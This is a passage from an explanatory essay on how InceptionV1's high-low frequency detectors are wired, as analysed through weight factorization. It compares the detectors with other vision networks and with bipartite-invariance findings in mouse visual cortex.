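K_{o,c}(a,b)\approx s^{\mathrm{HF}}_o(a,b)\,h_c+s^{\mathrm{LF}}_o(a,b)\,\ell_c,\qquad h_c\ge 0,\quad \ell_c\ge 0.
$$

The channel factors $h_c$ and $\ell_c$ measure how strongly channel $c$ belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. The spatial factors $s^{\mathrm{HF}}_o$ and $s^{\mathrm{LF}}_o$ are grids that show where activity in each group increases detector $o$'s activation. Together, these factors approximate 10,368 weights with 492 numbers.

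Ordinary NMF requires every number to be non-negative, which rules out inhibition. The one-sided version applies this rule only to the channel factors, so a group can excite a detector at one position and inhibit it at another. One way to compute it is to split the weights into their positive and negative parts, factorize both with the same channel factors, and subtract the resulting grids. This would fit the article's remark that it treats positive and negative influences separately.

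A small invented example has two detectors, two positions and three channels:

| Detector and position | Fine channel A | Fine channel B | Coarse channel C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-left detector, left | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Fine-left detector, right | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Fine-right detector, left | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Fine-right detector, right | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The HF factor has channel weights (2, 1, 0) and spatial weights (1, −1, −1, 1), listed from the top row to the bottom. The LF factor has channel weights (0, 0, 1) and the opposite spatial weights. Multiplying each factor's channel weights by its spatial weights and adding the two results reproduces the table exactly.

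Without the sign rule, one factor would be enough here, because the channel weights (2, 1, −1) combined with the HF factor's spatial weights also reproduce the whole table. The rule splits these channel weights into a fine group and a coarse group. In the trained network, too, the two spatial factors are nearly opposite, so the weights lie mostly along a single scale from coarse to fine. The split into two groups therefore comes partly from the method, but it is still informative that the channels line up by spatial frequency.

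The researchers ran the factorization against conv2d2 and also against conv2d1, one layer earlier. The table lists the five largest channel weights, or loadings, in each factor.

| Input layer | HF factor | LF factor |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

Doubling a channel factor and halving its spatial factor leaves their product unchanged, so only ratios within a factor are meaningful. The larger HF loadings therefore don't mean that fine-texture channels matter more. In conv2d2, the fifth-strongest channel has 59% of the strongest channel's loading in the HF factor and 77% in the LF factor, so both factors are spread over a group of channels.

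The factorization can't by itself show that the detectors share their inputs, because it gives all six the same channel factors by construction. The evidence for sharing comes from the individual grids and from how well the shared factors fit. *Weight Banding*, an article on a different pattern in network weights, factorizes the weights of each unit separately. Doing the same for each high-low frequency detector and comparing the channel factors would test the sharing directly.

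The quality of the fit is also uncertain, because neither article states what fraction of the weights the two factors account for. A fraction of 95% would leave little room for another mechanism, but at 60%, the part that the factors miss could include a substantial group of channels with stripes. *Visualizing Weights* calls these detectors a prominent example of units that a small number of factors can explain, while *High-Low Frequency Detectors* says that the factorization doesn't fully capture some exceptions, including conv2d2 181.

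### What the two factors respond to

A factor is a weighted sum of channels, so researchers can test it as if it were a unit. At each position, the response of the HF factor is $\sum_c h_c x_c$, where $h_c$ is the factor's weight for channel $c$ and $x_c$ is that channel's response. An image optimized to maximize this sum contained a generic fine pattern, and an image optimized in the same way for the LF factor contained a generic coarse one.

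These images could still reflect a few specific textures, so the researchers made artificial images that each contained one texture, and varied its frequency and rotation. Both factors' responses depended on the texture's frequency and only slightly on its rotation. Averaged over all rotations, the HF factor responded to high frequencies and the LF factor to low ones.

The result for frequency is clearer than the result for rotation. Each test texture combines two cosine waves at right angles. Suppose a channel prefers vertical waves, its response to a wave turned by an angle $\theta$ is $\cos^2\theta$, and its responses to the two waves add up. Its response to the texture is then

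$$
\cos^2\theta+\cos^2(\theta+90^\circ)=1
$$

at every rotation. A factor made entirely of such channels would appear to ignore orientation, even though it would miss fine horizontal stripes. Real channels won't follow this formula exactly, and a sharply tuned channel would respond less to textures at some rotations. Images with a single wave would be a stricter test.

The test also can't detect whether a channel prefers one side, because the texture is the same everywhere in each image. A channel that responds to fine texture, but most strongly on the left, would still pass. The result therefore supports the names of the two factors, but doesn't prove that every channel in them lacks a spatial layout.

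The scale of the frequencies is also unclear. The waves ranged from one to ten cycles across the image. At InceptionV1's input width of 224 pixels, ten cycles would give a wavelength of about 22 pixels. That is longer than the 19-pixel receptive field of a conv2d2 unit, so the test images may have been smaller. Because the article gives only proportions, readers can't convert its curves into cycles per pixel.

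### How the factors are arranged in space

For each of the six detectors, the LF factor excites where the HF factor inhibits, and the reverse. The two grids are close to equal in size and opposite in sign. If they were exactly opposite, the detector's total would simplify to

$$
z_o=s_o\star\Bigl(\sum_c h_cx_c-\sum_c \ell_cx_c\Bigr),
$$

where $s_o$ is the HF factor's spatial grid for that detector. The expression in brackets is a map of how fine the texture is at each place. The detector then applies a Sobel-like filter to this map, much as an edge detector applies one to brightness. This is the second filter of the filter-rectify-filter model.

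The factorization against conv2d1 produces the same clear arrangement, but it can't distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose a conv2d2 unit computes the contrast using a step on a fine-texture channel from conv2d1, and a mixed3a detector copies that unit with a single weight of 1. If we ignore the pooling between the layers, the expanded weights from the conv2d1 channel to the detector are the same step. Both accounts therefore predict steps two layers back, so only the weights from conv2d2 can show where the comparison happens.

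Neat spatial patterns are also not very distinctive. In *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained VGG-11 networks with filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and computed which spatial patterns account for most of the variation among each layer's weight grids. Every layer after the first used much the same small set of smooth patterns, regardless of filter size, and the set recurred across three image datasets.

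The set even appeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on random labels. In a later comparison with fixed spatial filters, however, networks trained on true and on random labels had only slightly similar weights across channels, at about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is the level for a random rotation. The shape of a grid may therefore reveal little about what a unit computes. For the high-low frequency detectors, the useful evidence is that the step has one sign in fine channels and the opposite sign in coarse channels.

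### What the expanded weights leave out

Expanded weights leave out both the bottleneck's ReLU and the max pooling before it. At least one published implementation also normalizes the responses there. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* says that removing the nonlinearities gives a poor approximation of the network's behaviour, but describes the result as a reasonable guide to what would happen if the units in between were active.

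A simple case shows how the ReLU can matter. Suppose bottleneck channel P computes fine minus coarse, and channel Q computes coarse minus fine. On its left side, a fine-left detector gives P a weight of +1 and Q a weight of −1. The expanded weight of a fine-texture channel on that side is

$$
(+1)(1)+(-1)(-1)=2.
$$

When the left side contains only fine texture, the total in Q is negative and the ReLU sets it to 0. The texture's real effect through P is 1, so the expanded weight has the correct sign but twice the correct size.

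Expanded weights can also hide an influence completely. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of conv2d2 89, one of the fine-texture channels, and mixed3b 345, a boundary detector two layers later. The boundary detector adds up high-low frequency detectors of both polarities. Expanded weights ignore the ReLU, so the paths from conv2d2 89 cancel, even though the channel still influences the boundary detector in the real network.

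These errors affect the two accounts unequally, because the lack of visible stripes is weaker evidence than the presence of steps. A large expanded weight requires at least one strong path, so the large weights in the steps are good evidence that fine and coarse channels reach the detectors. But a small expanded weight can mean either that there is no connection or that strong paths cancel.

Another concern is that the bottleneck's structure resembles the factorization. The bottleneck first mixes the 192 conv2d2 channels into 96 combinations, and the 3×3 convolution then places those combinations in space. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, this structure may partly explain why the two factors in InceptionV1 are so crisp.

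However, the bottleneck doesn't force the weights into two factors. A matrix with 54 rows never needs more than 54 independent factors, so a limit of 96 has no effect on it. But the bottleneck can make sharing easier during training, because once a bottleneck channel combines several fine-texture channels, every detector can use that combination. The detectors would then really share their inputs, but perhaps more neatly than in a network without a bottleneck.

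Frequency seems to organize connections even without a bottleneck. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) analysed the weights between the first two convolutional layers of another version of InceptionV1, using a factorization that doesn't constrain signs. Colour was the main property that determined which units connect to which, and frequency seemed to be the second. The same held for a version trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. The analysis used the absolute values of the weights, so it doesn't distinguish excitation from inhibition.

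There is strong evidence that steps on shared texture channels supply much of the detectors' input in InceptionV1. The evidence that they supply nearly all of it is weaker, because the quality of the fit is unknown and cancellation can hide other inputs. Switching off the steps while leaving other weights intact would measure their contribution, but neither *High-Low Frequency Detectors* nor *Visualizing Weights* reports such a test.

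### Other networks

If the detectors and their wiring depended on a quirk of InceptionV1, other networks shouldn't have them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* found similar individual units, rather than combinations of channels chosen to imitate the detectors, in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. It reports that each network's family of detectors covers the full circle of directions. It then repeated the factorization in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, but used InceptionV3 instead of InceptionV4 (see table).

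| Network | Layer with the detectors | Depth given | Input layer used in the factorization |
|---|---|---:|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | conv2d2, and separately conv2d1 |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | conv1_1 |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | None reported |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | None given | Conv2d_3b |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | B2_U1_conv1 |

The article defines depth as a layer's index divided by the number of layers, so the result depends on what counts as a layer. The figure for InceptionV1 fits a count that treats each of its nine Inception modules as one layer, making mixed3a the fourth of twelve, or 33%. Szegedy and colleagues instead count 22 layers with learned weights, which puts the end of mixed3a at the fifth layer, or 23%. The range of 29% to 33% is therefore less exact than it looks, although the detectors do appear fairly early in all four networks.

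The training images seem to matter less than one might expect. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places has what the article calls candidate detectors for at least three directions. According to the article, one could probably design an artificial set of images on which no such detectors would form. Entezari and Bair's blur-contrast boundary units are independent evidence that AlexNet's second layer contains units of this general kind, but they didn't factorize the weights.

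In all three factorized networks, the analysis again produced one clear HF factor and one clear LF factor, with nearly opposite spatial grids. The article says that these networks lack the bottleneck. This is true of the weights it factorized, because each set connects one layer directly to the next, so there was no need to multiply two sets of weights or ignore a ReLU between them.

ResNetV2-50 does have bottlenecks, though. *pytorch深度指南* (2019), a Chinese-language guide to the source code of well-known networks, explains that ResNets with 50 or more layers use 1×1 convolutions to change the number of channels around each 3×3 convolution, which reduces the number of weights the 3×3 convolution needs. In the table, B2_U1_conv1 is the 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, and B2_U1_conv2 is the 3×3 convolution after it. The result shows that the two factors don't come from multiplying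 weights together, but training with a bottleneck could still have encouraged the sharing.

AlexNet has no such reduction, so it is a better check on the effect of bottlenecks. But it provides little evidence for choosing between the two accounts, because its detectors are in the second layer. A first-layer unit applies only one linear filter before its ReLU, so it can't reliably detect which side a fine texture is on. The second layer therefore has no texture-contrast units to copy and has to make the comparison itself.

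AlexNet's first-layer units also include Gabor filters, so its HF factor can be invariant to orientation only if it combines filters with different orientations. In this version of the invariant-to-equivariant account, oriented channels together form a group that is invariant to orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* doesn't report the frequency and rotation test for AlexNet, so it is unclear how complete that group is.

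ResNetV2-50 is more useful for choosing between the accounts. Its detectors come after a 7×7 convolution and a series of three blocks, so contrast units could have formed in those earlier layers. The detectors still showed the step pattern. This makes it more likely that networks tend to place texture detectors on opposite sides even when they could use contrast units instead. The evidence would be stronger if someone confirmed that the earlier layers contain texture-contrast units, as conv2d2 seems to.

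No later study appears to have repeated the HF and LF factorization, in these networks or in newer ones. In the closest related work, Guth and Ménard also separated weights into spatial patterns and channel patterns. They kept five spatial patterns and their negatives fixed, trained only the weights across channels, and recovered most of the network's performance. Their method describes whole layers, so it can't show whether any particular family of units compares fine texture with coarse.

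## Why does a unit with its own spatial layout act as a plain high-frequency detector?

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* mentions some exceptions to its two-factor description but names only conv2d2 181. If the high-low frequency detector mixed3a 70 used this unit's two-sided layout, the weight grid between the two units should have a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the grid matches the HF factor's step, with positive weights on one side, negative weights on the other, and perhaps a slight positive bias overall.

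The article's only explanation is one tentative sentence suggesting that the unit may respond more strongly to high-frequency patterns despite its spatial layout. Most of the passage is equally cautious. The unit only "appears" to have a layout, and its weights are "consistent with" the HF factor. The firmest statement is that the expected stripe is missing.

That expectation holds only if conv2d2 181 and mixed3a 70 prefer fine texture on the same side. If their preferred boundaries were at right angles, the stripe would be missing under either explanation. The article implies that the directions match but doesn't report measurements of the unit's preferred direction. The unit's two textures might also differ in something other than fineness. If it preferred a fine hatch on one side and fine stripes on the other, fine texture would excite both sides, and we would have little reason to expect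 a stripe.

### Separating a step from a stripe

The slight positive bias could be a trace of the missing stripe, or it could have nothing to do with one. A simple decomposition separates the two possibilities. Turn the grid so that the detector's preferred boundary is vertical, and let $L$, $C$ and $R$ be the average weights in the left, middle and right columns. Then

$$
(L,C,R)=f\,(1,1,1)+s\,(1,0,-1)+t\,(-1,2,-1),
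$$

$$
f=\frac{L+C+R}{3},\qquad s=\frac{L-R}{2},\qquad t=\frac{2C-L-R}{6}.
$$

The flat component $f$ weights every position equally. The step component $s$ compares the two sides, and the stripe component $t$ compares the middle with the two sides. Averaging within columns removes any variation along the boundary, such as the 1-2-1 pattern.

The following grids use invented numbers, not the network's real weights:

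$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}7&1&-5\\7&1&-5\\7&1&-5\end{pmatrix},\qquad
B=\begin{pmatrix}6&3&-6\\6&3&-6\\6&3&-6\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Grid A is a step of 6 with 1 added everywhere. Grid B is the same step with 3 added to the middle column only. Both have $f=1$ and $s=6$, and both add up to 9. They differ only in the stripe component, which is 0 in A and 1 in B. The flat components are equal because a positive stripe includes a flat part:

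$$
(0,3,0)=(1,1,1)+(-1,2,-1).
$$

An overall positive bias is therefore consistent with both a step plus a small flat term and a step plus a weak stripe. To tell them apart, we have to compare the middle column with the average of the outer two. In A, both are 1, while in B, the middle column is 3 and the outer average is 0. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes the bias but doesn't report this comparison.

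The table shows what each grid adds to the detector's total when the input channel gives 1 at the listed positions and 0 elsewhere.

| Where the channel responds | Grid A: step plus flat | Grid B: step plus stripe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left column only | 21 | 18 |
| Middle column only | 3 | 9 |
| Right column only | −15 | −18 |
| Everywhere | 9 | 9 |

An ideal contrast unit responds mainly in the middle column, where the boundary is. Grid B uses that response much better than grid A does.

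*Frequency Regularization* (2025), a study of how regularization affects trained weights, uses a related decomposition. It takes the Fourier transform of each weight grid, in which the zero-frequency term corresponds to the flat component, and measures the power at each frequency. Power alone can't distinguish the two accounts here. With three columns, the power of the pattern that varies only from left to right is proportional to $s^2+3t^2$, so a step and a stripe can have the same power even though they differ in phase.

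Even $t=0$ doesn't completely rule out a stripe, because the overlap between neighbouring patches could make a trained stripe look almost flat. Comparing detectors would help to check this, because a flat term that comes from a blurred stripe should become negative in a detector that faces the opposite way.

### Possible explanations

The first explanation below comes from *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. The others are inferences from the network's architecture and from research on other units. No published study appears to have tested any of them on conv2d2 181.

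#### A stronger response to fine texture than to contrast

A unit can respond more strongly to one boundary polarity than to the reverse and still respond strongly to fine texture that fills its whole receptive field. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit's response is 4 in fine texture, 0 in a smooth region, 3 at a boundary with its preferred polarity and 2 at the reverse boundary. Its responses in the three columns are (4, 3, 0) when the fine texture is on the left and (0, 2, 4) in the mirror image.

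One simple way to choose weights for a fine-left detector is to subtract the second set of responses from the first:

$$
(4,3,0)-(0,2,4)=(4,1,-4).
$$

The result is mostly a step, with a slight positive bias. The middle weight is small because the unit responds almost equally to the two boundaries. If its responses were 5 and 0, the middle weight would be 5, and the stripe would be obvious.

This rule is only a guide, since training adjusts all the weights together and other channels may already provide the same evidence. But it makes the article's suggestion more precise. If the suggestion is right, conv2d2 181 should respond strongly to uniform fine texture, and reversing a boundary should change its response by a much smaller amount. This explanation is a reasonable first choice because it is simple and accounts for both the step and the bias.

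#### A layout too small for the next layer

The unit's receptive field is 19 pixels wide, so each side covers roughly 10 pixels. The effective area is probably smaller. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effective receptive field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one, and that pixels' influence follows a bell-shaped curve. By comparison, the left and right columns of mixed3a 70's grid have centres 16 pixels apart.

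A contrast between two patches this small may be poor evidence of a boundary at the larger scale. Gravel, for example, has many places where a cluster of small stones lies beside one smooth stone. A small contrast unit could respond throughout the gravel, and max pooling would help fill the gaps between its responses. The next layer would then receive a map much like that of a fine-texture detector.

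If this explanation is right, the unit should respond strongly to irregular fine textures but weakly to a perfectly regular check pattern, whose fineness is the same everywhere. If the unit just preferred fine texture, it should respond strongly to both.

The next layer can generally use the orientation of small features. Olah and colleagues show a small circle detector in mixed3a that combines earlier curve detectors with different orientations. Pooling blurs the position of a response but keeps each orientation in its own channel. The problem would therefore have to be that small texture contrasts are unreliable evidence of larger ones, not that pooling erases their direction.

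#### Several features in one unit

Conv2d2 181 might respond to texture contrast in some images and to plain fine texture in others, as two separate features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found mixed units of this kind in the same network. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on its first five layers, including conv2d2. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of a layer's responses, $x$, as

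$$
x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,
$$

where $b$ is a constant, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ lists how much that feature contributes to each channel. Training encourages most features to be inactive at any one time.

The closest parallel is mixed3b 376, a boundary detector that responds more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. It also split conv2d1 44 into brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Gorton presents these as examples from early work rather than a systematic survey, and doesn't discuss conv2d2 181.

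If a feature involves several channels, its weight grid is a combination of theirs:

$$
G_{o,i}(a,b)=\sum_c K_{o,c}(a,b)\,d_{i,c}.
$$

This could reveal a stripe that is hard to see in any single channel. Suppose conv2d2 181 had grid B and a plain fine-texture channel had rows of (6, 0, −6). A contrast feature that raised the first channel and lowered the second by the same amount would have rows of (0, 3, 0), which is a pure stripe. With grid A, the rows would be (1, 1, 1), which has no stripe.

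If this explanation is right, the photographs that excite the unit should fall into two groups, with different sets of other channels active in each. The strongest examples might all come from one group, so Gorton also sampled weaker ones, dividing each feature's range of responses into ten equal intervals.

#### A grid shared through the bottleneck

The bottleneck before mixed3a's 3×3 convolution could also produce the step. *Visualizing Weights* notes that units in such layers often respond to several unrelated things because so much information passes through so few channels. If a bottleneck channel combines conv2d2 181 with ordinary fine-texture channels, each detector has only one 3×3 grid of weights for that channel, so it applies the same spatial pattern to all of them.

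The bottleneck forces two conv2d2 channels to have the same pattern only under a specific condition. Let $U_{k,c}$ be the weight from conv2d2 channel $c$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and let channel $c'$ be a plain fine-texture detector. If $U_{k,181}=\lambda U_{k,c'}$ for every $k$, with the same constant $\lambda$, then

$$
K_{o,181}(a,b)=\lambda K_{o,c'}(a,b)
$$

for every unit $o$ in the 3×3 branch. The two grids would have to match in all 128 units of the branch, not just in the high-low frequency detectors. If they matched only in the detectors, the bottleneck wouldn't be forcing them to match, although it could still have made the sharing easier to learn.

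InceptionV1 can pass a stripe through an even narrower bottleneck, as it does for the vertical boundary detector mixed3b 345. That unit's number places it in the 5×5 branch, where Szegedy and colleagues list 32 bottleneck channels for 256 inputs. The high-low frequency detectors that feed it have similar stripes and can share bottleneck channels. A stripe for conv2d2 181 alone would be harder to produce, but the architecture doesn't rule it out.

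#### Both routes together

Mixed3a 70 could use conv2d2 181 mainly as evidence of fine texture and slightly as evidence of contrast. Its grid would then resemble grid B, and the reported bias would be part of a weak stripe. In that case, the bias should reverse in detectors that face the opposite way. A constant flat term would instead give the same small bias for every direction.

This explanation is compatible with the others. A unit that responds strongly to fine texture and slightly to polarity would produce a large step and a small stripe, as in the subtraction example. The weights would still come mostly from the unit's response to texture, so a small stripe would not make the connection mainly equivariant-to-equivariant.

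### What one connection can show

The weights between two units can have a clear spatial order even when the input unit has its own layout that goes unused. Mixed3a 70 receives only a map of numbers from conv2d2 181, so a plain fine-texture channel that produced the same map would have exactly the same effect. A step in the weights is therefore not evidence that the input unit lacks a layout.

A step also does not always mean that the layout is unused. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit in which green-purple contrast units feed centre-surround units, which respond to one colour in the middle and the other around it. The weight patterns match those of the high-low frequency circuit with inputs and outputs swapped, so each contrast unit has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. This sign reversal uses polarity, because on a purple spot surrounded by green, green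 lies to the left of purple at the left edge but to the right of it at the right edge.

So the same kind of grid can mean different things depending on what the later unit detects. Mixed3a 70 detects a single change in frequency across its field, not a spot with an edge on each side, so the interpretation in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* is still the natural one.

The size of a weight can also mislead. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that weights produced by features sharing the same units are a central problem for reading circuits. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how neural networks work internally, measured how individual weights in a trained transformer affected its training loss and found both helpful and harmful weights at every size. InceptionV1 is not a transformer, but the result is a reason not to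 assume that a visible step is useful.

Conv2d2 181 also sends its output to the rest of mixed3a, which has fourteen other high-low frequency detectors and 241 units of other kinds. Any of these units could use conv2d2 181's spatial layout, even if mixed3a 70 doesn't.

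## Are the two sides of the receptive field equally tolerant of where a pattern lies?

In some neurons in the mouse brain, one part of the receptive field accepts a fine texture wherever its details fall, while the other part needs a coarser pattern in a fixed position. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* and call it bipartite invariance. The two sides of a high-low frequency detector look like mirror images, because the HF and LF factors that feed it have nearly opposite spatial grids. From that symmetry alone, we might expect shifting the hummingbird's feathers slightly to matter as little as shifting the blurred background beside them.

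### Mapping what a neuron tolerates

The neurons are in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Ding and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each and recorded thousands of neurons with a microscope, using a fluorescent marker of their activity. They repeated 100 of the photographs ten times each and kept those for testing.

Next, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. All the neurons share the network's three convolutional layers, but each has its own readout. The model also corrects for eye position, running and pupil size. After an adjustment for noise in the recordings, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses to the test photographs was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

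The model can try far more images than a mouse could ever view. For each neuron, Ding and colleagues first optimized a single best image. They then made 20 noisy copies of it and adjusted them to be as different as possible while still exciting the neuron. They call the results varied exciting inputs. The adjustment minimizes

$$
L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j}d(I_i,I_j).
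$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, and $d$ is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images within the receptive field. The first term penalizes any image whose predicted response is below 85% of the best response. The second term increases the distance between the two most similar images. Ding and colleagues used the largest $\lambda$ that kept every image above the 85% threshold.

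Shifting a texture increases pixel distance, because moving fine stripes by half a cycle swaps light and dark. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* does not reward such shifts, so images that differ in pixels can reveal a tolerance for position that the earlier method would miss.

Ding and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated versions of two standard types of neuron. A simple cell responds to stripes in one position, and a complex cell responds to stripes of one orientation wherever they fall. The procedure produced nearly identical images for the simple cells and stripes in different positions for the complex ones. Real neurons covered the range between the two. Some kept responding when the texture shifted anywhere in the receptive field, but many tolerated shifts in only one part of it. University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026), a press release about the study, presents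 this second group as a new discovery alongside simple and complex cells, but the continuous range suggests there is no sharp line between the types.

The following day, Ding and colleagues showed the mice the synthetic images and recorded from the same neurons. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images evoked on average 75% of the response to the best image, a little below the 85% the model predicted. In a separate test of 149 neurons, they showed ten of each neuron's varied images 20 times each. From those responses, they estimate that a single varied image typically evokes 64% to 73% of the best response.

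A neuron might respond to the varied images only because they resemble its best image. To test this, Ding and colleagues changed the best image in random directions, keeping the results closer to it than any of the varied images were. These controls evoked only 55% as much response as the varied images. The neurons therefore tolerate the changes in the varied images better than smaller, random changes.

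### Is one side really fixed?

To test the two-part description, Ding and colleagues built images from it directly:

$$
I=m_V\,T+m_F\,I_{\text{best}}.
$$

The mask $m_V$ covers the variable part of the receptive field and $m_F$ covers the rest. $T$ is a random crop from a larger texture optimized so that its crops excite the neuron. They placed the variable part where the 20 varied images differed most, and chose its size to balance a strong response against variety. The fixed part always comes from the best image.

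This procedure gives every neuron a variable part and a fixed part, even if the neuron has no such division. The evidence for such a division comes from how well the resulting images work compared with alternatives. The table shows responses recorded in the animals.

| Image | Response | Compared with |
|---|---:|---|
| Texture crops across the whole receptive field | 31% | Varied images |
| Texture crops in the variable part, fixed pattern in the rest | 86% | Varied images |
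| Best image with the fixed part masked out | 74% | Best image |
| Best image with the variable part masked out | 33% | Best image |
| Two-part image with random natural patches in the fixed part | 55% | Two-part image |
| Two-part image with another neuron's texture in the variable part | 74% | Two-part image |

The first two rows are the main evidence for the asymmetry. Letting the texture move everywhere removes most of the response, but confining the movement to one part preserves most of it. The variable part also contributes more to the response, since masking it out reduces the response much more than masking out the fixed part.

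The fifth row is harder to interpret. Natural patches often contain fine detail, so they might reduce the response because fine detail on that side inhibits the neuron, rather than because the neuron needs one particular coarse pattern. A high-low frequency detector would react in the same way. The HF factor inhibits it on the low-frequency side, so feathers there should lower its response even if it tolerates any smooth pattern.

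A better control optimizes a separate texture for each part and lets both textures move. If the fixed part only needed a coarse pattern, it should respond well to crops from a suitable coarse texture. The preprint *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, by Ding, Tran and colleagues, reports that these images evoked 69% of the response to the two-part images. The fixed part therefore seems sensitive to position, but only partly, since the response fell by about a third. The figure also comes from the model, not from recordings.

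The preprint also reports a test of whether the neurons need two separate regions, using images that blend the best image with a moving texture over the whole receptive field. In the model, these blended images reached 88% of the two-part images' response and 75% of their variety. Separating the regions improves the description, but by less than one might expect from the difference between 86% and 31%.

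#### Could eye movements produce the asymmetry?

Small eye movements are a serious alternative explanation because they affect fine patterns more than coarse ones. A movement of 3 degrees shifts a pattern that repeats every 6 degrees by half a cycle, but shifts one that repeats every 60 degrees by only a twentieth. A model fitted without exact eye positions may therefore learn the position of coarse patterns but miss that of fine ones. The neuron would then appear to tolerate shifts only on its fine side.

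Ding and colleagues trained separate models on trials with small and large eye movements and found that the two-part structure was stable. Even their strictest selection allowed movements of up to about 2.9 degrees, half a cycle of the finest gratings in a later test. These movements may have exaggerated the tolerance for fine texture, although the model corrects for measured eye position. They hadn't erased the differences between images, since a classifier could use the activity of the whole V1 population to tell which of two varied images a mouse was viewing. Its median accuracy was 80%, where chance is 50%.

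The result doesn't seem to depend on the recording method. Ding and colleagues found similar levels of two-part tolerance when they recorded V1 neurons with electrodes instead of a microscope.

### How closely the neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors

A neuron could have one tolerant part and one fixed part without preferring different spatial frequencies in them. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the tolerant part preferred finer patterns than the fixed part, and in about 5% the preference was clearly reversed. Most neurons therefore match a high-low frequency detector in this respect, but a minority don't.

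Ding and colleagues then put natural patches of different fineness into one part at a time while keeping the best image in the other. For most neurons, the model predicted stronger responses to finer patches in the variable part and to coarser patches in the fixed part. The effects were small, with median correlations between patch frequency and predicted response of 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part. A correlation of −0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so a patch's content matters far more than its fineness.

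In another test on the model, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced the bird and the background with gratings. They used equal numbers of four kinds of image, and the table gives the share of neurons whose most exciting image was of each kind.

| Difference between bird and background | V1 neurons |
|---|---:|
| None, a single grating throughout | 0.9% |
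| Frequency only | 39.2% |
| Orientation only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |

Most of the simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating. Summed across the rows, 77.5% of V1 neurons preferred an image with a frequency difference, and 59.9% preferred one with an orientation difference. Each kind of difference appeared in half of the images, so the preference for frequency contrast is clearer. The variable part also tended to line up with the finer grating, whether that grating filled the bird or the background. The neurons were therefore responding to the frequencies and not the objects, much as high-low frequency detectors respond to a watermark.

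#### What the study found in artificial networks

In the preprint's abstract, Ding and colleagues claimed that similar two-part patterns strongly activate certain units in artificial networks, and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. They left both statements out of the published abstract. In the published discussion, they say only that their finding closely parallels high-low frequency detectors, citing the Distill article, and that two-part tolerance may be common to biological and artificial vision.

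The published study doesn't test this possibility, because it doesn't analyse the responses or weights of any image classifier. Ding and colleagues fitted their networks to mouse neurons or simulated cells and used them to predict responses, not to study how weights produce a contrast. The proposed parallel therefore extends only to the preference for different frequencies on the two sides. It is unknown whether high-low frequency detectors also have one tolerant side and one fixed side.

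### What nearly symmetric weights imply

Nearly symmetric weights don't require equal tolerance, because whether a pattern's exact position matters depends on the channels and not on the grids.

A detector with equal weights can have the same asymmetry as the mouse neurons. For example, it might have a weight of +1 on a fine-texture channel at the left and +1 on a coarse-texture channel at the right. The fine channel gives 3 wherever the texture's details fall, while the coarse channel gives 3 for a dark patch and 0 for a light one. The total is 6 for the preferred image and stays at 6 when the fine texture shifts. Shifting the coarse pattern by half a cycle replaces the dark patch with a light one and lowers the total to 3. If the detector also had a weight of +1 on a coarse channel that responded to light patches instead of dark ones, the total would stay at 6 after either shift.

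InceptionV1's pooling may favour the fine side too. The max pooling before mixed3a acts on conv2d2 positions that are 4 pixels apart. Suppose a channel's response to a wave with phase $\phi$ is $\max(0,\cos\phi)$. Along one row, pooling over three positions gives

$$
\max\bigl(0,\cos(\phi-\delta),\cos\phi,\cos(\phi+\delta)\bigr),\qquad
\delta=\frac{4}{\text{wavelength in pixels}}\times 360^\circ.
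$$

For a wave that repeats every 12 pixels, $\delta$ is 120 degrees, and the result never falls below 0.5. For a wave that repeats every 24 pixels, $\delta$ is 60 degrees, and the result is 0 over a sixth of the cycle. So the same pooling step makes the network more tolerant of shifts in the finer pattern than in the coarser one.

Real channels may already be insensitive to phase, since conv2d1 merges filters that respond to opposite patterns of light and dark. In that case, pooling would add little tolerance, and both sides could be equally tolerant. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* doesn't show whether they are, because its tests of the two factors varied frequency and rotation but not phase.

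### Similar responses and similar wiring

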